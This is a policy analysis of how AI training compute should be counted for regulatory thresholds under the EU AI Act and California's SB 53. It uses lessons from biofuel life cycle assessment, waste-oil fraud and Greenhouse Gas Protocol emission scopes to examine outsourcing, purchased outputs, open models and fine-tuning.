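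According to the US Department of Agriculture's memorandum *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022), the environment regulator's 2010 analysis had put ethanol's greenhouse gas emissions 21.4 per cent below petrol's. Replacing its estimate of domestic soil carbon loss with Lark and colleagues' moved the result to at least 24.3 per cent above. The regulator had already taken the consequential approach and allowed for some land-use change, but the result still depended heavily on the soil carbon estimate.

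The Renewable Fuels Association, the ethanol producers' trade group, issued its *Preliminary Rebuttal to PNAS Report* (2022) on the day the study came out. The association accused the researchers of worst-case assumptions and cherry-picked data, and pointed out that a conservation group had funded them. Both sides had an interest in the result. Because Lark and colleagues used observed prices and fields, their estimate has a firmer basis than a pure forecast. But they still had to estimate what farmers would have planted without the policy, which nobody can observe.

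Richard Plevin, Mark Delucchi and Felix Creutzig made the general argument in 2014 that attributional assessment "misleads policy makers" about climate benefits. If an attributional study finds that a biofuel has 20 per cent lower emissions than petrol, readers tend to assume that switching fuels will cut emissions by 20 per cent. The method cannot support that prediction because it ignores how markets respond. Plevin and his colleagues conceded that the results of consequential assessment are uncertain and depend on the scenario.

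The article drew several replies, which the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Life Cycle Assessment Misleads Policy Makers* lists. Dale and Kim (2014) raise a strong objection in their title, *Can the Predictions of Consequential Life Cycle Assessment Be Tested in the Real World?* A prediction about how a decision changes total emissions is hard to test because nobody can see what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. Sangwon Suh and Yi Yang wrote about the "uncanny capabilities" of consequential assessment, and Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2014) answered them in *Response to “On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA”*. *Coupling attributional and consequential LCA* cites Tillman's older defence of attributional studies, that they help people find where a process could improve.

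Guinée, Cucurachi and colleagues (2018), in *Digesting the alphabet soup of LCA*, call this argument one of the field's most enduring debates, and Provost Savard (2024) was still debating whether attributional studies may subtract the burdens of products that a co-product replaces.

Neither approach can replace the other. Attributional figures suit reporting because a company can check them against its meters and invoices. But a government deciding whether to promote ethanol needs a consequential estimate of what will change, even if it is rough. Ecometrica's *Consequential and Attributional Approaches to LCA* (2008), a guide for policy makers, warned that European biofuel reporting tended not to distinguish between the two, so people could apply the wrong method or mix both in one study.

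### Recycled material

Recycling lets several products in turn use metal that was mined and smelted only once. There are two main ways to assign the burden of that mining and smelting among them.

The recycled-content method assigns the whole burden of making new metal to the product that first uses it, and assigns later products only the burden of collecting and reprocessing the scrap. When a product's metal will be recycled, the credit method subtracts from that product's burden the burden of making the new metal that the scrap will replace. The 2020 amendment to ISO 14044 requires the subtracted amount to be added to the next product's burden.

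Suppose that making a kilogram of new metal causes 10 kg of emissions and recycling it causes 1 kg. The new metal is used in a car, then recycled and used in a bridge, where it stays permanently.

| Method | Car | Bridge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycled content | 10 kg | 1 kg | 11 kg |
| Credit | 10 + 1 − 10 = 1 kg | 10 kg | 11 kg |
| Each maker picks the better method | 1 kg | 1 kg | 2 kg |

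Both methods account for all 11 kg, but the recycled-content method favours builders who use scrap, while the credit method favours manufacturers whose products are easy to recycle. If the carmaker uses the credit method and the builder uses the recycled-content method, neither counts 9 kg of the emissions. ISO 14044 guards against this within a single study by requiring similar treatment of material entering and leaving a system, but it cannot ensure that two companies publishing separate studies choose the same method.

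ISO 14044 also allows practitioners to divide the original burden by physical properties, economic value or the number of later uses, in that order of preference. If they expect five uses, they could assign a fifth of the burden to each, but someone has to forecast the number of uses when the metal is new.

### When waste counts as zero

Under ISO 14044, burdens go to a process's useful products and not to its waste. The EU's biofuel rules treat waste oils similarly, counting no emissions from before their collection. This is reasonable, because nobody plants oil palms to produce old frying oil. But the rule also lets a trader make fresh oil, whose earlier emissions do count, more valuable by calling it used. US officials have investigated whether suppliers do this with virgin palm oil, which is cheaper than used oil, according to Farm Policy News' *EPA Investigating Used Cooking Oil Import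 Authenticity* (2024).

Much of the suspicion rests on trade volumes. According to figures from the campaign group Transport & Environment, reported in Securing Industry's *Rising demand for used cooking oil driving fraud* (2024), Europe burns about 130,000 barrels of used cooking oil a day, roughly eight times what it collects. That ratio shows that Europe depends on imports, but it isn't evidence of fraud. The group's stronger evidence is that export figures from countries such as China, Indonesia and Malaysia are inconsistent. Such discrepancies are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show which shipments were mislabelled or who mislabelled them.

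Investigators have confirmed less fraud than is suspected. When S&P Global (2023) reported on fraud investigations in Germany and Ireland, the certification body ISCC had already revoked some suppliers' certificates. In a later case, ISCC suspended a certified fuel producer in the United Arab Emirates for 48 months for "lack of cooperation". S&P Global reported that Germany's regulator had a "strong suspicion" that the producer did not exist, although an auditor had certified it for making fuel from several kinds of waste.

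ScandAsia's *Finnish Neste suspected palm oil fraud in Malaysia as well* reports that an undercover reporter handed in fresh palm oil as used oil at a Malaysian collection point, where the collectors mixed it with the rest without checking it. The investigation concerned a supplier to Neste, a Finnish fuel company, but found no direct evidence that Neste had used such oil. In an earlier dispute, the US Department of Agriculture stated that Neste had received Indonesian palm oil disguised as used cooking oil from China. Fastmarkets' *Neste challenges USDA’s UCO fraud claims* reported Neste's reply that its own analyses did not support this.

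In February 2026, Indonesian authorities detained 11 people on suspicion of bribing officials to help disguise palm oil as palm oil mill effluent, an oily waste from the mills. SourceMaterial's *Indonesian exporters in palm oil probe supplied European fuel majors* (2026) traced sales from companies under investigation to Neste and the Italian energy company Eni. Palm Oil Magazine's *Alleged POME Fraud in Indonesia Raises Red Flags* (2026) found no indication that either buyer knew of any misconduct. InfoSAWIT (2026) reported that samples from 2023 to 2025 matched palm waste, not pure palm oil, in Neste's tests.

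The suspected motive in Indonesia was to avoid a higher export tax on palm oil, so the case is weaker evidence about carbon accounting than it first appears. But it does suggest that people will relabel a product when physically similar products face very different rules. Governments can respond by making the categories easier to distinguish. The Star's *Malaysia will crack down on fraud in used cooking oil exports* (2025) reported that Malaysia's palm oil board was reviewing its standards to separate used cooking oil more clearly from sludge palm oil, another waste product.

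### Questions for anyone counting compute

Training compute has no functional unit. A developer that trains one model with 1.05×10^25 FLOP crosses the EU's upper threshold, while a developer that trains two specialised models with half that compute each does not, even if customers use the pair as a single product. This leaves open whether compute should be counted for each model or for the service that people use.

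Erben and colleagues exempt operations that together use less than 20 per cent of training compute from detailed tracking. ISO 14044's test is whether an omission could change the conclusion, which for a threshold is the side of the line a model falls on. A developer at 2×10^24 FLOP could leave out another 4×10^24 because the model would stay below the threshold either way. The example model has 6.5×10^24 before its synthetic data is counted, so the same omission would change the result. Applying ISO's test in this way is an inference, but it would let developers far below a threshold keep simple records and require more from those close to it.

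Life cycle practitioners insist that the shares of a divided burden add up to the total, so that no burden is left out or counted twice. This matters if somebody will sum the results, but regulators who apply a threshold look at one model at a time. They may therefore have less reason to divide a teacher model's compute among its students than an environmental accountant has to divide a farm's emissions.

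The biofuel dispute raises the question of whether a compute count is meant to record the operations that belong to a model or to change what developers do. If synthetic data does not count, developers may use more of it, and regulators could not foresee this from an attributional total. Regulators could use consequential reasoning to write the boundary rule, then have developers apply it with attributional records. No life cycle standard prescribes this combination for compute, but it would avoid asking each developer to model the whole industry.

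Finally, someone must be able to check whether a zero is justified. If the example developer passed off its private synthetic data as public, the Commission's exclusion would bring the model back below the EU's upper threshold. Neste could at least send samples of its oil to a laboratory, but a finished dataset does not reveal how much compute went into it. That leaves open what record would prove that the data qualified for the exclusion, and who would keep it.

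## Whose compute counts: lessons from emissions scopes

Firms often share the work of building a model. One company may pre-train it on rented chips, a subsidiary may run the reinforcement learning, and an outside supplier may generate the synthetic data. If each firm counts only the computation it runs, all three can stay below a threshold that the finished model exceeds. Companies face a similar problem when they report greenhouse gas emissions. One firm's power station may burn coal to run a second firm's factory, which makes parts for a third. Many companies that report emissions follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), a set of accounting standards that a research institute and a business association launched in the late 1990s.

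### How the Greenhouse Gas Protocol assigns emissions

A company first decides which operations count as its own. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) describes the options in the current standard. Under equity share, a company counts an operation's emissions in proportion to its ownership. Under the control approach, it counts all emissions from operations it controls and none from others. It can define control financially, as the ability to direct an operation's policies for its own economic benefit, or operationally, as full authority over how the operation runs.

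Suppose two companies own a cement works that emits 100 tonnes. Company A owns 60 per cent and runs it, and company B owns 40 per cent. If both use equity share, they report 60 and 40 tonnes. If both use control, they report 100 and 0. The total is 100 tonnes either way. But if A uses equity share and B uses control, they report 60 and 0, and neither company counts the other 40 tonnes in its direct emissions. If A uses control and B uses equity share, they report 140 tonnes between them.

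The GHG Protocol plans to drop equity share, which only 2 per cent of companies disclosing emissions to the non-profit CDP used in 2023. It would recommend financial control and keep operational control as an alternative, but redefine it. Under the new definition, a company would have operational control if it had the "power or practical ability" to direct an operation's policies or daily activities, whatever the legal ownership. If several parties were involved, the one with the most power to do so would have control. GHG Protocol (2026) expects to consult on a combined standard with ISO in the second quarter of 2027 and to publish it in late 2028.

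Once a company has settled which operations are its own, it sorts emissions into three scopes:

- **Scope 1** is what its own operations emit directly, such as exhaust from its lorries.
- **Scope 2** is what others emit to produce the electricity, steam, heat and cooling it buys.
- **Scope 3** is everything else in its value chain, from its suppliers' factories to its customers' use of its products.

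A tonne of carbon dioxide from a coal-fired power station is scope 1 for the power company. If the electricity goes to a steelworks, the same tonne is scope 2 for the steelworks, and scope 3 for the carmaker that buys the steel and the mine that sold the coal. All four companies report it, as the standard intends. Scope 1 figures should add up to actual emissions if companies draw their boundaries consistently, but scope 3 figures aren't meant to be added across companies. Scope 3 is meant to show each company which emissions it could influence, even when it doesn't run the source. The carmaker, for example, could buy its steel from another supplier.

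The GHG Protocol gives this influence as one reason for proposing to make scope 3 reporting compulsory in its main corporate standard, where it is now optional. Under the draft, a company could leave out at most 5 per cent of the scope 3 emissions it is required to report, and at most 1 per cent each of its scope 1 and scope 2 emissions.

Scope 3 figures are often rough. Many companies multiply what they spend on steel by the steel industry's average emissions per dollar, so a carmaker that switches to a cleaner supplier at the same price still reports the same total.

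### How companies can lower the reported figure

The best evidence of misleading reductions comes from scope 2, which companies calculate in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid, while the market-based method uses the contracts a company has signed. Suppose a factory uses 1,000 megawatt-hours a year from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Its location-based figure is 400 tonnes, but its market-based figure can fall to zero if it buys renewable energy certificates for 1,000 megawatt-hours. Each certificate gives its owner the right to claim one megawatt-hour of renewable generation, and generators can sell certificates separately from the electricity. If the certificates come from a wind farm that would have run anyway, buying them does not reduce the 400 tonnes emitted.

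Anders Bjørn and colleagues measured the effect in a study published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2022. According to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*, they examined 115 companies whose climate goals the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) had certified. Most of the scope 2 reductions these companies reported between 2015 and 2019 came from certificates. University of Edinburgh's *Firms inflate green energy claims, study finds* adds that certificates let some firms announce reductions three times as large as they could have otherwise. Bloomberg's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits* reported that if the companies continued this way, 42 per cent of their pledged scope 2 cuts would not be real.

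The finding about 2015 to 2019 is firmer than the 42 per cent figure, which assumes the trend continues. Both figures are evidence about the climate only if certificates add little renewable generation. University of Edinburgh Business School's *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022) cites earlier research suggesting that they probably add none. The sample is also unusual, since companies with certified targets have more reason than most to buy certificates. Still, the study shows companies can meet a target mostly by buying a cheap legal claim when the rules allow it.

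A company can also cut its reported emissions by selling its most polluting assets. In 2021 Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold their stakes in Umuechem, a Nigerian oil field, to a private operator. The sale removed the field's emissions from the sellers' totals, but the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, reported that flaring (burning off unwanted gas) then rose sharply, increasing those emissions. Companies sell oil fields for many reasons, and this case doesn't show that the sellers wanted to improve their figures, but the accounting effect is the same either way.

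Outsourcing has a similar effect. A manufacturer that replaces its own lorries with a hired haulier moves the fuel emissions from scope 1 to scope 3. If it reports only scopes 1 and 2, as the current standard allows, its report leaves those emissions out.

The GHG Protocol has a partial remedy for both. When a company sells a large operation, it must recalculate its emissions for the base year, the past year against which it measures progress, as if it had never owned the operation. This keeps the sale from looking like a reduction. The same applies to outsourcing, unless the company reports the outsourced emissions under another scope. Compute thresholds have no base year to recalculate, so the rule has to count outsourced work in the right total from the start.

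### The dispute over hourly matching

The GHG Protocol responded to criticism of certificates by proposing stricter rules in its *Public Consultation Scope 2* (2025). Companies can currently match certificates to their electricity use over a whole year. The proposal would require large companies to match them hour by hour, and would require that the clean electricity could plausibly reach the place where they use it.

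Annual and hourly matching can give very different results. Suppose a data centre uses 1 megawatt-hour of electricity every hour and buys certificates from a solar farm that generates 3 megawatt-hours an hour for eight hours a day. Both total 24 megawatt-hours a day, so under annual matching the data centre's electricity counts as 100 per cent renewable. Under hourly matching, only the electricity used during the eight sunny hours counts, or 33 per cent.

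GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, most of which opposed or doubted the hourly rule. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that 22 per cent of respondents strongly favoured the rule, but only 12 per cent of businesses did. Opponents mainly worried that it would discourage companies from buying clean energy and be hard to administer and audit, and many wanted to keep it optional. Many respondents also objected in principle, because they consider the market-based method a record of what a company buys, which needs no physical link to the electricity it uses.

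Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62 per cent of respondents, and the companies would have to do the extra work. The low support is therefore better evidence about the burden of that work than about accuracy. But the concern about discouraging buyers could be right even if it is self-interested.

Supporters argue that demand for clean energy matched by the hour would pay for new clean generation at times when the grid lacks it. In an open letter, the Clean Air Task Force, an American non-profit, accepted that the change would make zero emissions harder to claim and called this "a strength rather than a defect" (CATF, 2026). *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how Google tracks clean energy by the hour with more detailed certificates, which is some evidence that hourly records are feasible. It is weak evidence about what an ordinary manufacturer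 could manage, although the proposal would exempt most organisations from hourly matching.

The GHG Protocol's standards board seems to be moving towards two separate figures. GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Secretariat presented two theories of how companies' purchases help the climate. One is that strict matching finances new clean power where and when companies need it, and the other is that loose rules attract more buyers and so more money. In an informal poll, a supermajority of the board supported developing a separate measure for each theory, with different claims attached to each measure. The poll was not a final decision, and the technical experts still have to work out the details.

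SBTi has also compromised. It has left hourly matching optional for now but will require major energy users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation each hour, according to Trellis reporting cited in Wright (2026), *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*.

In the meantime, the GHG Protocol advises companies that want to start early to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of climate projects separately, without subtracting one from another. Regulators could likewise have developers separately report the operations they ran, those they bought and those they inherited from earlier models. Contracts could then not reduce the reported number of operations a developer ran itself.

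### Passing emissions along with the product

In a 2021 *Harvard Business Review* article, accounting scholars Robert Kaplan and Karthik Ramanna proposed an alternative to scope 3. They objected that scope 3 counts the same emissions several times and relies on averages instead of suppliers' own data. In their E-liability system, the seller passes a product's accumulated emissions on to the buyer, much as a manufacturer's cost accounts add the cost of materials to the cost of the finished product.

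A steelworks might buy ore, coal and electricity with 30 tonnes of accumulated emissions, emit another 70 tonnes itself and make 50 tonnes of steel. Each tonne of steel then carries 2 tonnes of emissions. When a carmaker buys a tonne of steel, those 2 tonnes of emissions move from the steelworks' account to the carmaker's. The carmaker adds its own emissions and divides the total among its cars.

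Each tonne of emissions is in one company's account at a time, so auditors can check the accounts the way they check warehouse stock. What a company had at the start, plus what it bought and emitted, minus what it passed on, should equal what it has at the end. A steelworks that passes on only 1 tonne of emissions per tonne of steel is left with 50 tonnes of emissions it can't explain.

Critics object that E-liability leaves emissions after the sale out of the seller's accounts. Most of the emissions from oil come from burning it, but an oil producer would account only for those from finding, extracting and refining it. Whoever burns the fuel would record the rest. That avoids double counting, but it gives investors a poor picture of how much the producer's business depends on other people's emissions.

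Another objection, a practical one, is that the system depends on every supplier taking part. The carmaker needs figures from the steelworks, which needs them from the mine, and companies would have to fill any gaps with the industry averages that Kaplan and Ramanna wanted to replace. The system also doesn't settle how to divide emissions from a shared process, so a soybean processor would still have to choose whether to divide them by weight or by price between buyers of oil and buyers of meal.

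### Affiliates, contractors and partners

Control is more useful than ownership for deciding whose compute counts. Developers often train on chips that belong to a cloud company. The electricity for those chips falls under the cloud company's scope 2, but the training run is the developer's because the developer decides what the chips compute. The same reasoning applies when a contractor or foreign subsidiary runs reinforcement learning on the developer's instructions.

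*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), which proposed the whole-project test, goes further by counting what a developer incurs through its own activities, purchases and partnerships.

To see how much this can matter, suppose the example model's developer does the pre-training, an affiliate does the reinforcement learning, and an unrelated AI company sells the synthetic data. The table leaves out the experiments and the training of the teacher model.

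| Computation | FLOP | Developer's own legal entity | Everything the developer controls | Control plus purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.5×10^24 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement learning by an affiliate | 2×10^24 | no | yes | yes |
| Synthetic data from another company | 4×10^24 | no | no | yes |
| **Total** | | **4.5×10^24** | **6.5×10^24** | **1.05×10^25** |

Only the widest rule puts the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. With the narrowest rule, the developer can cut its total by more than half without changing the computation.

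Existing law isn't entirely clear about affiliates. California's SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own when it applies the $500 million test, but its definition of a frontier developer refers only to computing power the developer itself has used. A company whose affiliate did a third of the training could argue that it had used fewer than 10^26 operations. A court might well reject the argument, but the legislature could rule it out by adding affiliates to the definition.

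Partnerships show why equity share is a bad model for thresholds. Suppose two companies each contribute 6×10^25 FLOP to a joint model. If each counts only its own half, neither passes California's 10^26 FLOP threshold, although the model took 1.2×10^26. Dividing a cement works' emissions between its owners makes sense because half the emissions do half the damage, but each partner in a joint model can use the whole model. For a threshold meant to track capability, the regulator should therefore total the model's compute before deciding which partner is responsible for the duties. This recommendation is an inference, but the total would be the same under Casper and colleagues' definition of a developer, in which formal partners count as one.

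Their definition is weaker where partners have no formal agreement. They explain that it would stop companies from splitting a project by passing published models between them, so long as the companies had a contract. Two companies with the same investors and an informal understanding could still divide the work. The GHG Protocol's draft test of practical ability would help because it is based on who directs the work, regardless of legal form. It would also be harder to apply, since outsiders would have to investigate who makes the decisions rather than read a contract.

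### Outputs bought from another company

A company that buys outputs from someone else's model usually can't tell how much compute produced them. Casper and colleagues would let the company estimate the amount from what it knows about the model and from the market price of compute, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset that has no quoted price.

Price gives only a loose estimate. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and sustains 4×10^14 operations per second. A dollar then buys 7.2×10^17 FLOP, and $10 million buys 7.2×10^24. If the example developer paid another company $10 million for synthetic data, the FLOP behind it would depend on how much of the money the seller had spent on computing:

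| Share of the price spent on computing | FLOP behind the data | Model's total, with 6.5×10^24 of its own training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.2×10^24 | 1.37×10^25 |
| 50% | 3.6×10^24 | 1.01×10^25 |
| 10% | 7.2×10^23 | 7.2×10^24 |

The developer knows what it paid but not the seller's profit margin, and whether the model crosses the EU threshold depends on that margin. A regulator could tell developers to assume that the full price went to compute unless the seller provides a better figure. This would normally overstate the total, giving developers a reason to demand records from sellers. Casper and colleagues' separate cost threshold would be another safeguard, because an auditor can check an invoice even when nobody will disclose the FLOP count.

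Casper and colleagues' rule also treats buying a teacher model's outputs differently from training the teacher. If the example developer trains a teacher for the project, all 2×10^26 FLOP of that training count. If it buys the same outputs from a company that had already trained the teacher, the rule counts the compute incurred through the purchase, which they discuss only as the compute used to answer queries. On that reading, and leaving out the experiments, the student's total falls from about 2.1×10^26 to 1.05×10^25 FLOP, even though the student is identical. Developers would then have a reason to buy outputs from each other, just as manufacturers can reduce their scope 1 emissions by outsourcing.

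The difference is easier to defend if the threshold is meant to identify developers with large resources, because the buyer never needed enough chips to train the teacher model.

### Open models and datasets

Casper and colleagues give two reasons for exempting open resources from others. First, published models and datasets often have poor records of their origins, so precise figures for the compute used to make them may be impossible to find. Second, anyone can already download these resources, so the resources set a "zero-effort floor" for what people can do.

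The second reason is stronger than it may seem, because placing duties on one company that builds on a capable, freely downloadable model does nothing about everyone else who has the original. The regulator can still influence what the company adds. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a small addition can greatly change a model's abilities, so the exemption works only alongside a separate rule for developers who modify strong open models.

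They also propose an exception for a developer's own releases. Without it, a developer could use 9×10^25 FLOP on a base model, publish it, download it again and restart the compute count from zero for the next stage. Regulators could count the compute used for anything the same developer had openly released within, for example, six months before the new model's development began. If the next stage took 2×10^25 FLOP, the total would be 1.1×10^26 and the model would exceed California's threshold.

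A developer could wait seven months, after which the 9×10^25 FLOP would no longer count toward the threshold. But waiting is a disadvantage in a fast-moving field, and publishing would give competitors the same base model, so few companies would publish a leading model only to avoid a threshold. The exception matters more for developers that publish their models anyway. They could time each new project to start just after the six months end, or start early and call the work something else.

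A fixed period has little to do with the reason for the exemption. A base model is as freely available a week after release as a year after, and its contribution to the next model doesn't fade. A simpler rule, which Casper and colleagues don't propose, would count a developer's own earlier models whenever it builds on them, whether or not it has published them. The developer has the records, so the argument about missing information doesn't apply, and the stricter rule would burden only those who did the original training. But it would put companies that publish their work at a disadvantage against rivals who build on it for free, which may be why a time limit is attractive.

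### A ledger of inherited compute

In a more ambitious solution based on E-liability, every set of weights (a model's trained parameters) and every dataset could carry a record of the computation used to produce it. Developers would copy that record into the account of whatever they built next. No law or standard requires such records, and the design here is inferred from the emissions proposals.

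The example model's ledger would list 6.5×10^24 FLOP for its own training, 4×10^24 for synthetic data and 2×10^26 inherited from the teacher. The regulator could decide which lines to count. If it changed its boundary rule, developers could recalculate their totals from the same records.

Kaplan and Ramanna's arithmetic doesn't work well for AI models, though. A steelworks can divide its emissions among 50 tonnes of steel because it can sell each tonne only once, but a developer can copy a model's weights any number of times, and nobody knows in advance how many outputs the model will produce. Suppose the example's synthetic data made up 2 per cent of the teacher's total output. Dividing the teacher's compute by output would assign the student 4×10^24 of the teacher's 2×10^26 FLOP. If the teacher's total output later grew tenfold, the student's share would fall to 4×10^23, although the student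 hadn't changed.

Full attribution avoids this by counting all upstream compute toward every descendant model. It has a precedent in Scope 3, where several companies report the same tonne of emissions because each depends on the activity that produced it.

Double counting within a single model is still a mistake. Suppose a base model took 6×10^25 FLOP to train, and two companies each spent another 10^24 to make their own version. A third developer then trains a small model on data generated by both versions. Adding the two inherited totals gives 1.22×10^26, which is above California's threshold. But the base model was trained only once, so the correct figure is 6.2×10^25, which is below the threshold. The ledger therefore has to identify every earlier model, not just give a total.

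Full attribution also removes E-liability's built-in check. Under E-liability, a steelworks that understates the emissions it passes on keeps the rest in its own account. But a developer that sells outputs under full attribution keeps its whole total whatever it tells the buyer, so it has nothing to lose by understating. The buyer would usually prefer a lower figure too, so an outsider needs to check it. Erben and colleagues point out that compute providers may be able to verify how much compute a developer used without seeing its proprietary information. A cloud company's records can support the total for a training run on its chips, but they won't show which earlier models produced the data.

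Whether developers can fill in the ledger at all depends on where their inputs came from:

| Input | Who could know the compute behind it | Can the developer record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own earlier models | The developer | Yes |
| Work by affiliates and contractors | Whoever ran it | Yes, if the contract requires records |
| Outputs bought from a closed model | The seller | Only if the seller discloses it, otherwise by estimate |
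| An open model with published size and training data | Anyone, approximately | Yes, as an estimate |
| An open model or dataset without such details | Perhaps only its creator | Often not |
| Web pages with unlabelled AI text | Nobody | No |

The lack of training compute figures from closed sellers is the most important gap that regulators could fix. Developers rarely publish these figures, and the earlier guesses about Claude models show that even close observers can be wrong by a factor of three. A law could require sellers to report the figure confidentially to the regulator, with the buyer receiving only a reference number. Regulators would find it harder to reach sellers in countries without such a law, or those that resell outputs from several models at once.

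A disclosure rule would not help with web text, because the people who posted it mostly kept no record of which model they had used, and many have since edited it. A regulator also cannot recover the history of a dataset that volunteers assembled years ago.

Under the GHG Protocol's proposals, a company with no contract for some of its electricity would have to assume that it came from fossil fuels if no suitable average exists for the grid's unclaimed electricity. A compute regulator could likewise assume that bought outputs of unknown origin came from the largest model on sale at the time. Honest buyers could avoid this penalty by getting records. The regulator would have to exempt web pages, though, since nobody could get records for them.

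A workable ledger would therefore cover a developer's own models, work done under its direction, and private data or weights it bought, and would assign a high default value to missing entries. It would leave out open resources from others, largely as Casper and colleagues recommend. The main remaining gap would be a model that its owner publishes to benefit someone else. The person who downloads it has no purchase to declare, so the ledger would show no inherited compute.

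## Fine-tuning, continued training and merged models

Anyone who downloads a published model can train it further, and the company that made it usually keeps training it too. A regulator has to decide whether to add the compute from this later training to the existing count or start a new one. That depends on whether the changed model is still the same model, and the EU's AI Act doesn't define "model" clearly. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), this makes it uncertain whether the act covers some modified models. The European Commission's guidelines partly address this, with one rule for the original developer and another for everyone else.

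### The original developer's later work

The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run. Any later work on the model by the developer, or by someone the developer pays, counts as part of the same model, even after release. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, stresses that such work never creates a new model.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8.5×10^24 FLOP, releases it, and uses another 6×10^23 FLOP on an update every three months. The third update brings the total to 1.03×10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold, so the developer has to notify the European Commission. The Commission expects providers to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle. If each update started a fresh count, the model could improve for years without reaching the threshold.

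A developer could challenge the rule by arguing that training after release doesn't count, because Recital 111 mentions only work done "prior to deployment". The Commission could reply that each update comes before the deployment of the updated version, though it doesn't make this argument in the guidelines.

Compute is harder to count when development branches. Suppose the developer instead makes five specialised versions of the 8.5×10^24 FLOP model, spending 5×10^23 FLOP on each. Each version has had 9×10^24 FLOP of training, but if all five count as one model, as a literal reading suggests, the total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP. The lower figure makes more sense for a threshold meant to track capability, because no version gained anything from the extra training given to the other four.

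### The one-third rule for other firms

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider, the party with duties under the act, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP.

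The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of text takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed threshold would include minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones.

The modifier may not know the original figure. If it can't estimate it either, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which can be far lower:

| Original model | Its training compute | Bar if the modifier knows this | Bar if it doesn't |
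|---|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 3×10^25 | 10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |
| Without systemic risk | 9×10^24 | 3×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 |

A company that adds 5×10^24 FLOP to the larger model therefore takes on duties if the original developer did not disclose its compute figure, but not if the developer published it. For the smaller model, nondisclosure lowers the threshold for taking on duties by a factor of about 90. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 as the general-purpose threshold in July 2026, so the lowest of these figures still applies.

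A strict default gives modifiers a reason to ask the original developer for its training compute figure, but the developer loses nothing by refusing. Modifiers of open models can often estimate the figure themselves.

Few companies are likely to be affected for now. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Those that do need to cover only the modification in their documentation, copyright policy and data summary. But if the original model had systemic risk, a modifier that exceeds the threshold also takes on the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

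Responsibility for modifications below the bar is less clear. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider is probably responsible, unless the modifier releases the model under its own name. Yet the act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed. Orrick suggests that providers require this disclosure by contract. That is difficult for open models, which qualify for the act's open-source exemptions only if their licences allow free modification.

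Judged on compute alone, the one-third rule can also let a model cross the systemic-risk threshold without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5×10^24. The total of 1.05×10^25 FLOP is above the threshold. But the addition is less than a third of the original, so the second company isn't a provider under the indicative test, and the first company's own model is still below 10^25. The same can happen with any original model between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. This gap is an inference from the guidelines' arithmetic. The Commission could still find that the change was significant, or itself designate the model as having systemic risk.

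### Several modifiers in a row

Suppose Firms A, B and C train the 3×10^25 FLOP model further, each adding 8×10^24 FLOP to the previous firm's version. Together they add 2.4×10^25 FLOP, or 80 per cent of the original compute, but each firm stays below the bar of 10^25. If the additions were summed, Firm B would cross the bar, because the total would reach 1.6×10^25 FLOP.

The guidelines contain no rule for summing successive modifications. Orrick finds that the guidelines leave open whether even one company's modifications add up, and advises companies to keep track in case they do. Summing one company's modifications seems the better reading, because otherwise the company could split one training run into several stages and call each a separate modification. The case for counting one company's training toward another's total is much weaker, because the second company may not know how much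 training the first did.

The result also reverses here when the original model's training compute is secret. If none of the three can find or estimate it, the threshold is 3.3×10^24 FLOP, and all of them become providers.

A regulator could borrow the cumulative cut-off from life cycle assessment, though no current rule does. The regulator would keep a running total of the compute added since the last version that had a responsible provider, and assign the duties to whoever takes the total past a third. Firm B would then be responsible after doing only half of the added training. That seems harsh, but Firm B could plan for it if each version came with a record of inherited compute.

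### California's two definitions

California's SB 53 counts computing power differently for models and developers. According to the text reproduced by the California Department of Technology, a frontier model's total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The definition of a frontier developer includes only computing power the company itself uses.

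Suppose Firm A trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and Firm B adds 2×10^25. The finished model took 1.1×10^26 operations, so it appears to be a frontier model. But neither firm used more than 10^26, so the model has no frontier developer and nobody has to publish a transparency report for it. If Firm A had done all the training, it would have had to publish one.

The statute refers to modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so a court might count only one developer's compute. The model would then not be a frontier model, and the outcome would be the same.

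The narrow definition of a developer works sensibly when the original model is already above the threshold. A university that lightly fine-tunes such a model takes on no duties, while the original developer keeps its own. The definition leaves a gap only when the original developer was also below the threshold.

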